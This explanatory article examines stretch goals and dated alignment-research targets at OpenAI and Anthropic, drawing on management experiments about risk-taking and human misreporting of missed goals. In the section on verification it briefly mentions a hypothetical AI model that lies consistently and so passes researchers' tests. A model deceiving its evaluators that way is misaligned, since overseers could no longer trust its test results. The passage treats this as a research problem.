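# Stretch goals and dated targets in alignment research at AI companies

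## Stretch goals, dated targets and alignment research

A stretch goal is a goal that an organization sets even though it seems impossible with the means at hand. A dated target is a stated result with a stated deadline. Some goals are both, such as President Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s. Since 2023, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have published dated goals for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. OpenAI set the best-known of these goals, which was to work out within four years how to align AI far more capable than people. Management researchers have long studied whether such goals help, but the answer here also depends on the nature of alignment, which differs from a Moon landing in ways that affect the choice of a deadline.

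### What makes a goal a stretch goal

Some management researchers call any demanding goal a stretch goal. *The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011) reserves the term for goals that look impossible. In a later lecture, *Stretch Goals*, Sitkin defined a stretch goal as an organizational goal that is "seemingly impossible given current practices, skills, and knowledge" and whose true odds of success may be unknown. His definition has two parts, extreme difficulty (the goal looks out of reach) and extreme novelty (nobody knows a path to it).

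The usual example of a stretch goal comes from Southwest Airlines. According to What Matters' *How can you set stretch goals with OKRs?*, the airline was running out of money in 1972, sold one of its four planes and needed the other three to do the work of four. A manager calculated that this would work if each plane left the gate within ten minutes, when most airlines took almost an hour. The crews managed it, partly by copying motor-racing pit crews, according to Hirsch's *Which type of goal has the greatest impact on performance?* A fifty-minute target would have been hard but reachable by doing familiar things faster, whereas the ten-minute target required the airline to find a new way of working.

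It is also a success story. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* that advocates pick their cases after the fact, from among the successes. In their own experiments, they use "stretch" more loosely than Sitkin does, setting the goal at the 90th percentile of pilot test results, which some pilot participants had already reached.

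Whether a goal is impossible in Sitkin's sense depends on the organization, since a goal beyond one may be routine for another. Hirsch adds that a stretch goal is a performance goal, which is to achieve a tangible result, rather than a learning goal, which is to acquire a skill or body of knowledge. Hirsch cites some evidence that people who must first learn something new do better with a learning goal than with a specific performance target, and this arguably applies to scientists who lack an established method.

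Stretch goals are nonetheless common. *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023) reports a national survey in which roughly half of respondents said their employer had used one in the past year. Sitkin and his coauthors think the goals help only organizations with strong recent results and slack, which is spare money, staff or equipment they can risk on attempts that may fail. Duke University, where Sitkin teaches, treats "moonshot" as another name for a stretch goal. The word is more useful for a project that aims at a very large advance and has a high chance of failure than for the project's target.

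### Aspirations, forecasts, dated targets and commitments

Companies make several kinds of statements about the future that readers easily confuse. An aspiration is something a company would like to see happen but does not commit to bringing about. In the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic lists safety measures for the whole AI industry that it hopes to advance but "cannot commit to following" alone.

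A forecast estimates what will happen, whether or not anyone wants it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The roadmap also contains dated targets, such as building, by January 1, 2027, a system that investigates attempts to misuse Anthropic's models with little or no human involvement. Missing that target would not break a promise, since Anthropic (2026), in announcing the policy, described the roadmap's goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

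Failing to meet a binding commitment counts as a breach. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one such commitment. Anthropic has undertaken to keep at least its present level of protection on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Even this commitment binds only as long as Anthropic doesn't change its policy. Laws bind more firmly, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

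Dated targets do damage when people mistake them for forecasts or commitments. People who read a target as a forecast will believe that the company expects to succeed by the date, and people who read it as a commitment will expect consequences if the company misses it. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an OTexts textbook on forecasting, warns businesses against confusing goals with forecasts, and adds that managers too often set goals with no plan for reaching them. Technology firms often have an internal convention for distinguishing commitments from stretch goals. What Matters, which promotes one popular goal-setting system, separates "committed" goals, which a team must meet in full, from more ambitious ones, which most teams miss, and counts 70 percent of objectives achieved as success for most companies. The public has no such convention for interpreting a date on a company's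 website.

A commitment can also become a recommendation. GovAI notes that some of the industry-wide measures Anthropic now only recommends were commitments in its earlier policy. Anthropic says the strictest safeguards might prove impossible for one company acting alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objected that outsiders valued the old levels because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit that it had not done what it agreed to do. A dated target does not constrain the company, but it can still force that admission if it is worded clearly enough for others to see when the company has missed it.

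### Alignment, compute and interpretability

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In 2023, the main way to train a chatbot to behave well was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This method depends on people understanding the answers they judge. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, which it called superintelligence, so its existing techniques would not carry over to them. Jan Leike, who then co-led the company's work on the problem, told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the technical task is to align one AI system with one set of human values. He thought it just as necessary to answer the separate question of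 whose values those should be.

Compute is the processing capacity companies use to train, run and study AI models, usually measured in chips or chip-hours. Alignment researchers need it because they test their ideas by training and running models. OpenAI's 2023 plan needed much more, because the company wanted to build an AI system that would do alignment research, and the number of copies it could run would depend on how many chips it had. The same chips could serve products or train the next model, so a company that promises compute to alignment research is also promising to put that research ahead of some other uses.

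Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It is useful for alignment because a model might give reassuring answers for bad reasons, and its internal workings offer evidence that does not depend on those answers. Leike described an early attempt to automate the work, in which OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 write a plain-language explanation for every neuron (a small computing unit) in the much smaller GPT-2. Most of the explanations were not very good, he said, partly because most neurons do nothing that a person would recognize. He wanted methods that worked on both single neurons and a whole model, but most techniques at the time worked on only one of these. At least one company has since begun to use interpretability routinely. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards, which describe its tests of a model,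 featured evidence from interpretability.

### Why an alignment goal is hard to date

Builders can set a completion date for a bridge because they know the steps, but OpenAI said in 2023 that it had no solution for steering a superintelligent system and needed scientific breakthroughs. Leike told Filan that experts disagreed even about which directions were promising. The goal was therefore extremely novel in Sitkin's sense. Whether it was also extremely difficult is less clear-cut. Existing techniques could not achieve it, but OpenAI called the problem tractable and Leike said the four-year goal felt achievable.

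Verification is probably a worse problem. Southwest's managers could check their goal at the gate with a watch. OpenAI, by contrast, explained in a footnote that solving superintelligence alignment includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety communities. Success then depends on expert opinion, which no one can schedule. Leike worried more about not knowing how aligned a system is than about plainly misaligned systems, which he expected nobody to deploy. In his hypothetical example, a capable model is probably safe, but tests are inconclusive, a few experts still have doubts, and the company loses a billion dollars for every week it waits. The hardest case is a model that lies consistently, since it would pass the tests researchers use to check their success. More than three years later, the choice of measure was still unsettled. In October 2026,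 Anthropic retired the only goal under the alignment heading of its roadmap so that it could spend more time working out which goals are most effective for alignment.

The deadline that matters for alignment research is the arrival of dangerous systems, which the research team does not control. Leike said that if AI progress slowed, his team might lack a model good enough to automate the research (GPT-4, he said, was not) and the project would run late, but the need would also be less urgent. If progress sped up, superintelligence might arrive within the four years and the plan would have to change. A team can therefore miss its target date without doing harm, or meet it too late to matter. Kennedy's engineers had a competitor to worry about, but not a danger that could arrive before their work was finished.

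### Why companies announce dates anyway

Anthropic puts internal coordination first among its reasons for setting public goals. Many of the roadmap's goals require people in different departments to work together across reporting lines, and Anthropic hopes that a public goal will act as a "forcing function" that compels the company to do work it might otherwise put off. As evidence, it cites its earlier policy, which it credits with pushing it to build stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and it is better evidence for binding commitments than for dated targets, because the earlier policy required safeguards before a model could launch, while missing a roadmap date doesn't block a launch.

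OpenAI openly used its 2023 announcement to recruit. It told people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch. Leike repeated the appeal in his interview. A deadline presumably helps with recruiting because it presents a vague and disputed field as a project with an end.

Companies also use dated targets to communicate with people outside the company. Anthropic wants policymakers and customers to know where safety practices are heading, and hopes that other developers will publish goals too. The companies describe this as informing people, though a less flattering word would be "reassuring". OpenAI warned in its announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and could arrive within the decade. A company that believes this and keeps building more capable AI has an obvious interest in being seen to have a plan, though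 that doesn't make the plan insincere.

AI companies base their target dates at least partly on how fast they expect AI to progress. Leike said OpenAI chose a four-year deadline so that the results would still be usable if AI advanced very fast. Anthropic expects to have accomplished most of its goals by the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams.

These reasons do not all favour the same date. A company wants a date that its staff believe they can meet, so that they can coordinate around it, but it may prefer a bolder one for recruiting. If it bases the date on when it expects dangerous systems to arrive, the date does not indicate how long the research will take. Leike wanted a goal that was ambitious, achievable and early enough to be useful, but there may be no date that meets all three criteria.

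### Behaviour, resources and reporting

One way to judge a dated goal is by how the team behaves under it. According to Sitkin's lecture, people may search more widely, experiment more and persist longer, or they may become afraid, reach for quick fixes and pull resources away from routines that worked. They may also game the goal by meeting the stated measure without achieving its purpose. Hirsch gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which pressed its staff to sell at least eight products to every customer; thousands of bankers opened millions of accounts without the customers' knowledge. In research, gaming could be as mild as choosing an easier reading of "solve".

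A second test is to compare the money, staff or compute a company publicly says a goal will receive with what it actually allocates, wherever evidence of the allocation exists. Outsiders can rarely see how a company divides its chips, so they tend to take its public statements as proof of seriousness. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources familiar with OpenAI's alignment team, that the team never received the compute the company had promised it.

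The last is how a company reports a shortfall, the gap between the goal and the result. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether they met their goals. Leike told Filan that if OpenAI missed its goal, it would have to tell the public. Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly, and says in its roadmap that it will strive not to weaken goals simply because it cannot carry them out. A company may admit a shortfall plainly, but it may also set a later date, narrow the wording or remove the goal from the page. Readers can tell which it did only if they can still find the original text, which Anthropic keeps in an archive of its previous roadmap goals.

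## Experiments on stretch goals, effort and risk-taking

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory, which holds that people work harder and persist longer when given a specific, difficult goal than when told only to do their best. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) compare goals to a strong prescription drug that managers hand out too freely, but even they agree that specific, challenging goals raised performance across hundreds of experiments, dozens of tasks and thousands of participants on four continents.

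This evidence supports stretch goals less than their advocates suppose. The experiments usually compare a hard goal with a vague one, so they don't show whether a nearly impossible goal works better than a demanding one. The strongest results also come from simple, well-structured tasks, and Gary and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks as tasks become more complex. *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance*, an earlier version of part of their work, offers a plausible reason. Everyone knows how to do a simple task, so results depend mostly on effort, which a goal can raise. On a complex task, people first have to find a strategy that works, and a goal can make them look for one without making them better at finding it.

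Gerard Seijts and Gary Latham found that a learning goal can work better than a goal to reach a score when a task is complex and unfamiliar. For instance, an alignment team could aim to find and compare five ways of detecting that a model is lying, rather than promise to catch 99 percent of lies by a certain date.

### The airline experiment

Gary and colleagues compared stretch goals with moderate ones. They used a computer simulation of People Express, a real airline, in which participants run a start-up carrier for ten simulated years. Each quarter, participants decide on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and the range of services to offer. They need to grow the airline to earn a lot, but they can easily buy planes faster than it can train staff. Service then gets worse, passengers leave, and the airline must stop growing or go bankrupt. The simulation has no random events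 and everyone starts with the same resources, so any difference in profit comes from the participants' decisions.

In one of the two studies, 134 managers on an executive MBA course, with more than ten years of work experience on average, played in 50 teams of two or three. The researchers told half the teams that the board wanted a cumulative profit of $60 million by the end of year ten, and told the other half $315 million. Ten teams ran out of time and one made a data-entry error, which left 39 for the analysis. In the other study, 59 students played alone, with a goal of either $143.5 million or $820 million. They also had yearly milestones and could earn up to $65 by meeting them all. The moderate goals matched the median result in pilot tests, and participants were not told how others had done. Everyone played the ten years three times from the same starting point, and the researchers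 analysed only the third round.

| | Managers, moderate goal | Managers, stretch goal | Students, moderate goal | Students, stretch goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year profit goal | $60m | $315m | $143.5m | $820m |
| Median profit | $120m | $6m | $138m | $185m |
| Mean profit | $113m | $144m | $149m | $359m |
| Standard deviation | $113m | $219m | $114m | $533m |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
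| Reached the goal | – | 19% | 41% | 13% |
| Went bankrupt | – | – | 17% | 23% |

The bankruptcy rates come from *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance*, which covers only the students. A few of the other numbers differ slightly between the published article's text and its charts. The table uses the charts' numbers because they fit the reported ratios.

The clearest effect of the stretch goal was that profits varied far more. In both studies, most airlines with the stretch goal earned fairly little while a few earned a great deal. Among the students with the stretch goal, the top fifth earned 63 percent of the group's total profit. Their airlines had medians of 40 aircraft and 2,709 employees, compared with 6.5 aircraft and 464 employees for the rest of the group.

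The median result was much lower under the stretch goal among managers and somewhat higher among students, and neither difference was statistically significant. Among students, the mean was more than twice as high under the stretch goal, but this difference wasn't significant either. The researchers tested the logarithm of profit, which reduces the influence of the few very large results that pull the mean up. That test is reasonable for judging what a single airline can expect, but an investor who owned all thirty would care about total profit.

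The Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, is a rough measure of return for risk. It was lower under the stretch goal in both studies, though the difference was significant only among students. Seven of the 30 students with the stretch goal went bankrupt, compared with five of the 29 with the moderate goal. That is a difference of only two people, so the bankruptcy rates are less informative than they look.

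One result favours the stretch goal. Among students whose airlines survived, 18 of the 23 with the stretch goal earned at least $143.5 million, compared with 12 of the 24 whose goal was exactly that sum. Leaving out the bankrupt airlines makes the stretch group look better, because it had more of them. With those airlines included, 60 percent of the stretch group and 41 percent of the other group reached that sum, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. Still, this pattern would be expected if a very high goal helped some of the people who missed it.

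### How many participants gave up the goal

Gary and colleagues report that many participants abandoned the stretch goal, but they did not count how many did. The figure of about 80 percent in *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, is the share of participants who missed the stretch goal, some of whom may have pursued it to the end.

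The evidence that people abandoned the stretch goal comes from the students, who rated their commitment to the goal from 0 to 10 before each round. By the third round, average commitment had fallen from 5.4 to 4.0 under the stretch goal and risen from 5.8 to 6.1 under the moderate one.

Gary and colleagues used these ratings to estimate the goal each student was really pursuing. Their formula takes a weighted average of the assigned goal and the student's previous result, with commitment as the weight. For example, a student with a commitment of 4 out of 10 who had earned $185 million in the previous round would have an estimated goal of 0.4 × 820 + 0.6 × 185, or about $439 million. The average estimate for the stretch group was $438 million, 47 percent below the assigned goal, compared with 18 percent below for the moderate group. These estimates depend on the formula being accurate, since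 the researchers did not ask students what profit they were aiming for.

On this evidence, students who fell far behind drifted towards a goal close to what they were already earning. The researchers think others, whose airlines were near bankruptcy, just tried to survive. The evidence for this is more indirect. The questionnaires covered commitment and risk, so they inferred the switch to survival from a cluster of barely solvent airlines and from earlier work on managers close to failure. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword*, Gary describes a "vicious negative spiral" in which some managers came to believe the goal was unattainable, lost confidence and commitment, and eventually gave up.

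Such a spiral would help explain the lopsided results. A large gap between goal and profit leads people to try new strategies. If a new strategy works, the gap narrows and they become more committed to it. If it fails, the gap widens, and they either try something else, which may also fail, or aim lower. Small early differences therefore grow, while caution near bankruptcy saves some of the weakest airlines from failing. The students' behaviour fits this account. Before the last round, those with the stretch goal said they were more willing to take risks, averaging 6.2 against 4.4 on the researchers' scale. They also changed decisions by over 30 percent from one quarter to the next more often than everyone else, but made smaller changes about as often.

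### From a simulated airline to a research team

Research teams differ from students running a simulated airline in ways that could make a stretch goal either harder or easier to reach. The students' goal had a known solution. *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance* reports that one set of simple rules, such as hiring enough people to replace those who leave plus a fixed number for each new aircraft, beat the $820 million goal by 5 percent, and that more sophisticated strategies beat it by as much as 265 percent. Even so, only 13 percent of students reached the goal, and the odds are presumably worse in alignment research, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Alignment researchers do have years of training, whereas the students had 25 minutes of exercises and two practice rounds. But experience seems to have helped the managers only a little, since just 19 percent of their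 teams reached the stretch goal.

Another difference is how quickly people learn whether a strategy works. The same paper contrasts a toothpaste company, which can test a new product cheaply in one region and drop it if it fails, with an aircraft manufacturer, which must spend enormous sums before it has a plane to test. Searching for new strategies is more useful in the toothpaste business. Alignment research resembles both businesses, because a team can try an idea on a small model in days but can't check whether it works on a superhuman model until somebody has built one. The airline players saw their profits every quarter and could start again twice, so a stretch goal was probably more likely to help them learn than it would be in the hardest parts of alignment.

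The participants may have given up sooner because they had no say in the goal and could not revise it. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own goals, and people are probably slower to abandon a goal they helped to choose. Companies can also lower a goal that has become discouraging, though Gary and colleagues warn that this can become a habit of settling for less. They add that groups tend to take fewer risks than individuals, which might explain why the results were weaker among the teams of managers.

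The biggest difference may be in what counts as success, because scientists can copy a discovery wherever it is made, while a failing airline gains nothing from another airline's profits. A field with many teams might therefore benefit from goals that produce a few large successes and many failures. Gary told UNSW BusinessThink that aggressive targets similarly suit a venture capital firm that needs only one company in ten to pay off. The comparison works for alignment only if teams pursue different ideas and their failures do no harm. An investor can lose only the money invested, but a company that relies on a failed alignment method could harm people who had no part in the decision.

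The experiment also did not measure how stretch goals affect idea generation, which is what a research manager would most want to know. Gary and colleagues leave that question for later work. Participants in the simulation had no way to misreport their profits, so the experiment could not test for misreporting, one of the main risks of a goal that people cannot meet.

### The goal as a reference point

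Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, may explain the extra risk-taking. It holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. *Goals as Reference Points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999) argued that a goal can serve as this reference point. One of its test problems, reproduced in Collins's *Reference dependence*, involves two women who usually do 25 sit-ups. If one of them sets a goal for the day, the theory predicts that she will judge her total against that goal rather than the usual 25.

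This can lead to gambling. Suppose a team has a goal of 100 units of progress, and the pain of a shortfall equals the square root of its size. A safe project is certain to deliver 50 units, so the pain is √50, or about 7.1. A risky project has an even chance of delivering 100 units or nothing, so the pain is either 0 or √100, which averages 5. Both projects deliver 50 units on average, but the team prefers the risky one because its average pain is lower. The team would prefer it as long as the chance of success stayed above about 29 percent, where the average pain (0.71 × 10) equals that of the safe project. Just above that threshold, the team would give up a certain 50 units for a gamble that delivers only about 29 on average.

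If the goal is 50 instead, the preference reverses. The safe project now meets the goal, while the risky one still has an even chance of failing. The risky project might deliver 50 more than the team needs, but this would make up for the chance of failure only if a gain pleased the team as much as an equal loss hurt it. Most versions of prospect theory assume that losses hurt more, although psychologists dispute how general this is.

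Raising the goal beyond the reach of both projects makes the team less inclined to gamble. With a goal of 200, the expected pain is about 12.2 for the safe project and 12.1 for the even gamble, so the team barely prefers the gamble and would drop it if its chance of success fell below 46 percent. The gamble is most attractive when it would just reach the goal. The model also predicts weak motivation far from the goal. When the goal is 100, the first ten units of progress reduce the pain only from 10 to 9.5, while the last ten remove the remaining 3.2. Milestones are a natural remedy because they put a goal within reach, but they have to be attainable too. In the airline study, students with the stretch goal met an average of 1.1 of their eight yearly targets, compared with 5.2 for the moderate group, and their commitment fell despite these milestones.

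Gambling to reach a goal can be sensible, though, when time is running out and falling short is worthless. Jarecki and Rieskamp, in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, consider people who must reach a minimum within a limited time, such as earning at least $100 in five choices. Their best plan isn't always to take the option with the highest expected value each time. Someone who still needs $40 can take a safe $10 each time if four choices are left, but has to gamble if only one is. In alignment research, falling short usually isn't worthless, since a better way of testing or training models is useful even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. A team that treats partial progress as failure may take gambles it would be better off refusing.

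Evidence from outside the laboratory supports part of prospect theory. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, a large study of runners, examines how satisfaction varied with the gap between each runner's goal and finishing time. Missing the goal lowered satisfaction more than beating it by the same margin raised it, and each further minute from the goal mattered less, as the theory predicts. But satisfaction also jumped at the goal itself, which the theory does not predict. If research teams feel the same way, they have a reason to care about just meeting a target even when the last bit of progress has little value of its own.

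People may be cautious when they choose their own goals. *Partition at Your Own Risk* (2023) reports on 20,133 employees at 18 large firms who chose a goal and received a reward only if they met it. Nearly half chose lower goals than the researchers' benchmark predicted. When missing a goal costs people money, many aim lower to protect themselves. A company usually faces no such penalty for missing a research goal it has announced, so its leaders have less reason to be cautious. The researchers who must meet the goal may have had little say in it.

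People also differ in how they respond to the same reference point. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) reports three studies in which people's feelings about the reference point helped predict their risky choices. People who felt good about it were often more sensitive to losses, and people who felt bad about it often pursued gains. The square-root example therefore explains why gambling becomes tempting better than it predicts what a particular team will do.

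### Which organizations can afford a stretch goal

The airline experiment gave everyone the same starting resources, so it could not test the view of Sitkin and colleagues that stretch goals help only organizations with strong recent results and slack, meaning spare resources. Cunha, Giustiniano and colleagues explain in *Mission impossible?* (2017) that recent success matters because it gives people confidence that they can do something difficult. An organization that also has slack can use it to experiment. An organization with neither may lose money it needs on its first failed attempt, and its staff have little reason to think the next attempt will go better.

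Sitkin and colleagues also describe a paradox in which the organizations least able to bear the risk of stretch goals are the most tempted by them. The reference-point theory may explain this. A struggling organization is already below the level it regards as acceptable, so a gamble that could bring it back to that level looks better than a safe plan that would bring only a slight improvement. A successful organization with money to spare has less reason to risk what it has, even though it could more easily survive a failure.

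The framework is a theory with limited direct evidence. Three of its authors later reviewed the research in *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* and concluded that stretch goals probably harm learning and performance in most organizations that use them. In *The Stretch Goal Paradox* (2017), they describe Yahoo as an example of how such goals can fail. Field experiments would be more convincing than case studies, but they would require organizations to set different goals for similar business units and then stick with them, which Gary told UNSW BusinessThink most are not eager to do.

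Some famous successes don't fit Sitkin's framework. Southwest Airlines met neither of his conditions when it set its ten-minute goal, but its crews could try a new way of working at every landing and know within minutes whether it had worked. The framework barely covers this kind of fast feedback, which may sometimes make up for a lack of slack by limiting the harm from each failure.

Toyota has had both a success and a failure with stretch goals. According to UNSW BusinessThink, the company gave its engineers a year to create a vehicle with double the fuel efficiency. They tried 80 hybrid technologies before narrowing the list, and the result was the successful Prius. Toyota also set a stretch goal for market share, which led to corner-cutting, poor workmanship and the recall of thousands of cars. Because both goals were set at the same company, its wealth alone can't explain the difference.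 The fuel goal gave engineers a technical problem to explore, while the market-share goal required the whole company to produce and sell more.

Cunha and colleagues give an example with a longer timescale, the clean-up of Rocky Flats, a heavily contaminated site in the United States that held radioactive materials and explosives. Early estimates put the clean-up at 70 years and $36 billion, but it took ten years and cost $6 billion. This is an impressive case for a goal that managers themselves thought impossible, though the early estimates may have been a poor guide to what was possible. Cunha and colleagues also give some of the credit to citizens and local politicians, whose opposition and involvement helped make the project feasible.

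More slack does not always improve performance. *Cut them some slack*, a study of hospital staff, describes slack as a buffer that organizations can use to absorb disruption or try a new strategy. But *How slack resource affects hospital financial performance* cites research in which performance rises with slack up to a point and then falls, and a school of thought that regards slack as waste. None of this work identifies how much slack a stretch goal requires.

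The slack that matters for an alignment team is the resources the team itself can use, rather than everything the company owns. Researchers at a wealthy company may have a goal suited to a rich organization but too little compute to recover if their first approach fails.

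## Experiments on misreporting when a goal is missed

Most organizations, unlike the airline simulation, rely at least partly on people's own reports of their results. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether giving people a goal makes them more likely to claim falsely that they met it.

### The word-making experiment

The researchers gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters. After two practice rounds, the students did this seven times with different letters. The researchers told 57 of them to do their best. Another 44 had a goal of nine words a round but no reward for reaching it, and 53 had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. The first two groups received a flat $10. Nine words was the 90th percentile in a pilot test, the same standard Gary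 and colleagues later used for their stretch goals.

The students then had at least 25 minutes to check their own work against a Scrabble dictionary, and ticked a box for each round to report whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes. Those with the paid goal also took their earnings from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills and returned the rest. The experimenters left the room during the checking, so cheating seemed undetectable. But an extra final round had given each student a unique set of letters, which appeared on both the workbook and the answer sheet and let the researchers match the two without learning anyone's name.

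| | Do your best | Goal without pay | Goal with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Average share of missed rounds overstated | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Rounds with exactly eight valid words | 27 | 29 | 33 |
| Share of those eight-word rounds reported as nine or more | 14.8% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

The goals did not significantly raise the number of valid words students made, perhaps because a one-minute limit leaves little room for persistence. They increased false claims, although most students in every group reported honestly. About half of the false claims by students with a goal came from rounds when they had made exactly eight words. Students who lied in some rounds and admitted missing the goal in others averaged 7.46 valid words when they lied and 5.00 when they told the truth.

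Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern, because careless students should understate their results about as often as they overstate them. That was roughly true in the do-your-best group, but students with a goal erred mostly in their own favour. Only one student, however, took more money than the answer sheet justified, and the excess was one dollar. Schweitzer and his coauthors think lying about the result made it easier for students to justify taking the money.

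The evidence is weaker for goals without pay. Ten students with an unpaid goal overstated at least once, compared with six who were asked only to do their best. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, the result for paid goals would still be significant at the usual threshold, but the result for unpaid goals would not. The two groups with goals did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show how much of the lying was due to money.

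### Why near misses produce so many false reports

A simple model explains why people lie most about near misses. Suppose someone receives a reward B only if the reported result reaches the goal, and overstating the result by d units carries a penalty of k × d² in guilt or risk of exposure. A person who falls short by s units and lies will overstate by exactly s, because a smaller lie earns nothing and a larger one increases the penalty but not the reward. The lie is worthwhile if k × s² is less than B, or equivalently if s is less than √(B/k).

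With B = 100 and k = 4, the limit on exaggeration is √25, or 5 units. If the goal is 100, a person who achieves 97 reports 100, because the reward of 100 exceeds the cost of 36, but a person who achieves 94 reports the true result because exaggerating would cost 144. All the false reports come from people whose true results lie between 95 and 100, so reports pile up at exactly 100 and leave a gap just below it.

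People differ in how much lying bothers them. Someone with k = 25 will lie about a shortfall of less than 2 units, while someone with k = 4 will lie about a shortfall of up to 5. Across a large group, the share of people who lie therefore falls gradually as the shortfall grows, as it did in the word game. The reward can also include the satisfaction of reaching the goal, which would explain why some students lied when they could earn nothing by it.

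This model suggests that a remote stretch goal could produce less overstatement than a goal many people nearly reach. If the goal were 200, the person who achieved 97 would have to invent 103 units, at a cost of more than 42,000, and so would report honestly. But this holds only if the result is a number that is hard to inflate. If the goal is so vague that k is only 0.01, a reward of 100 is enough to justify overstating by up to 100 units.

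People with no hope of reaching a goal may also hide that they will miss it. In *Paying People to Lie*, the economist Michael Jensen (2003) describes a new chief executive who demanded stretch goals while leaving bonuses tied to meeting the budget. Within months, everyone else realized they would miss the new targets. Managers gave up on that year's targets and waited for lower ones. The chief executive did not find out until the last minute, too late to warn investors, and he lost his job.

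### Jensen's case for pay in a straight line

Jensen blamed this kind of behaviour on the way companies pay people. Under a typical bonus plan, managers receive nothing until they reach about 80 percent of their target, then a lump sum that grows with performance up to a cap at around 120 percent. Managers just short of the threshold have a reason to bring next year's sales into this year. Managers far below it have a reason to delay sales, since they will get no bonus this year anyway and the delayed sales make next year's easier to earn. At one manufacturer of heavy equipment, managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time, then paid to finish assembling them in a warehouse near the customer.

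Targets also give people a reason to lie before the work starts. Managers understate what they can do to get an easy target, and their superiors respond by demanding more than they think possible. The company then has no honest estimate of what it can achieve. A research organization could have the same problem if its scientists expect a candid forecast to become their next deadline.

Jensen's remedy was to pay the same amount for each unit of performance, wherever the target lies. If the company in the earlier example pays 1 per unit, a result of 100 still earns 100, but overstating by d units now brings in d and costs 4 × d². The most profitable lie is one-eighth of a unit, whatever the true result, for a net gain of one-sixteenth. If telling any lie also caused a small fixed amount of guilt, nobody would lie. The same guilt would hardly deter someone three units short of a target under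 the earlier pay scheme, who stands to gain 64 by lying.

Jensen acknowledged that under straight-line pay, dishonest managers could still earn more by inflating their results, and that companies would need good controls to catch them. He also cited the word-making experiment as evidence that people may lie about meeting a goal even when no pay depends on it.

In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon pointed out that theory alone cannot show which pay system leads to more cheating. If guilt hardly grows with the size of a lie, pay that rises in proportion to reported output could encourage very large lies. They had 158 Canadian business and economics students play the same word game under three pay schemes. One group earned 40 cents a word, another earned $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, and a third earned $3.60 for each round in which they ranked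 at or above the 85th percentile of their session.

The groups made similar numbers of valid words, but over seven rounds, students with the nine-word target claimed an average of 4.3 words too many, compared with 1.5 for those paid by the word and 1.6 for those who competed with each other. Students with the target again cheated most when they narrowly missed it, and each additional word of shortfall reduced the odds of cheating by roughly three-quarters. The results support Jensen, although the researchers ran only one session for each pay scheme, so something peculiar to a session could have affected the comparison. Straight-line pay also did little to restrain the worst offender, a student paid by the word who claimed 38 of that group's 79 false words.

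This experiment also shows that independent review is a weak safeguard if the people under review can change its results. Another student marked each workbook before its owner reported a result, but the owner could change the marks. In the target group, 46 percent overruled a correct mark in their own favour at least once, compared with about 25 percent under the other schemes. Some of these students may have sincerely believed that a disputed word was valid.

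The way an employer presents piece-rate pay may also affect cheating. In the experiment in *Unintended consequences of performance incentives* (2020), students solved maths problems for pay and could cheat. When the researchers framed piece-rate pay as a loss, both performance and cheating increased.

A company that announces a research goal faces a similar threshold even if no bonus depends on meeting it, because solving a problem attracts far more praise than nearly solving it. The company can reduce the temptation to misreport by publishing how far the work has progressed instead of only whether it met the goal.

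### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

In 2009, two of the researchers behind the word-making experiment co-wrote *Goals Gone Wild*, which discussed the experiment's results alongside a series of business scandals. At the retailer Sears, managers set car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and the staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Employees of the disk-drive maker Miniscribe shipped bricks to customers to meet their shipping targets. The paper argued that in many situations the damage from goals outweighs the benefits.

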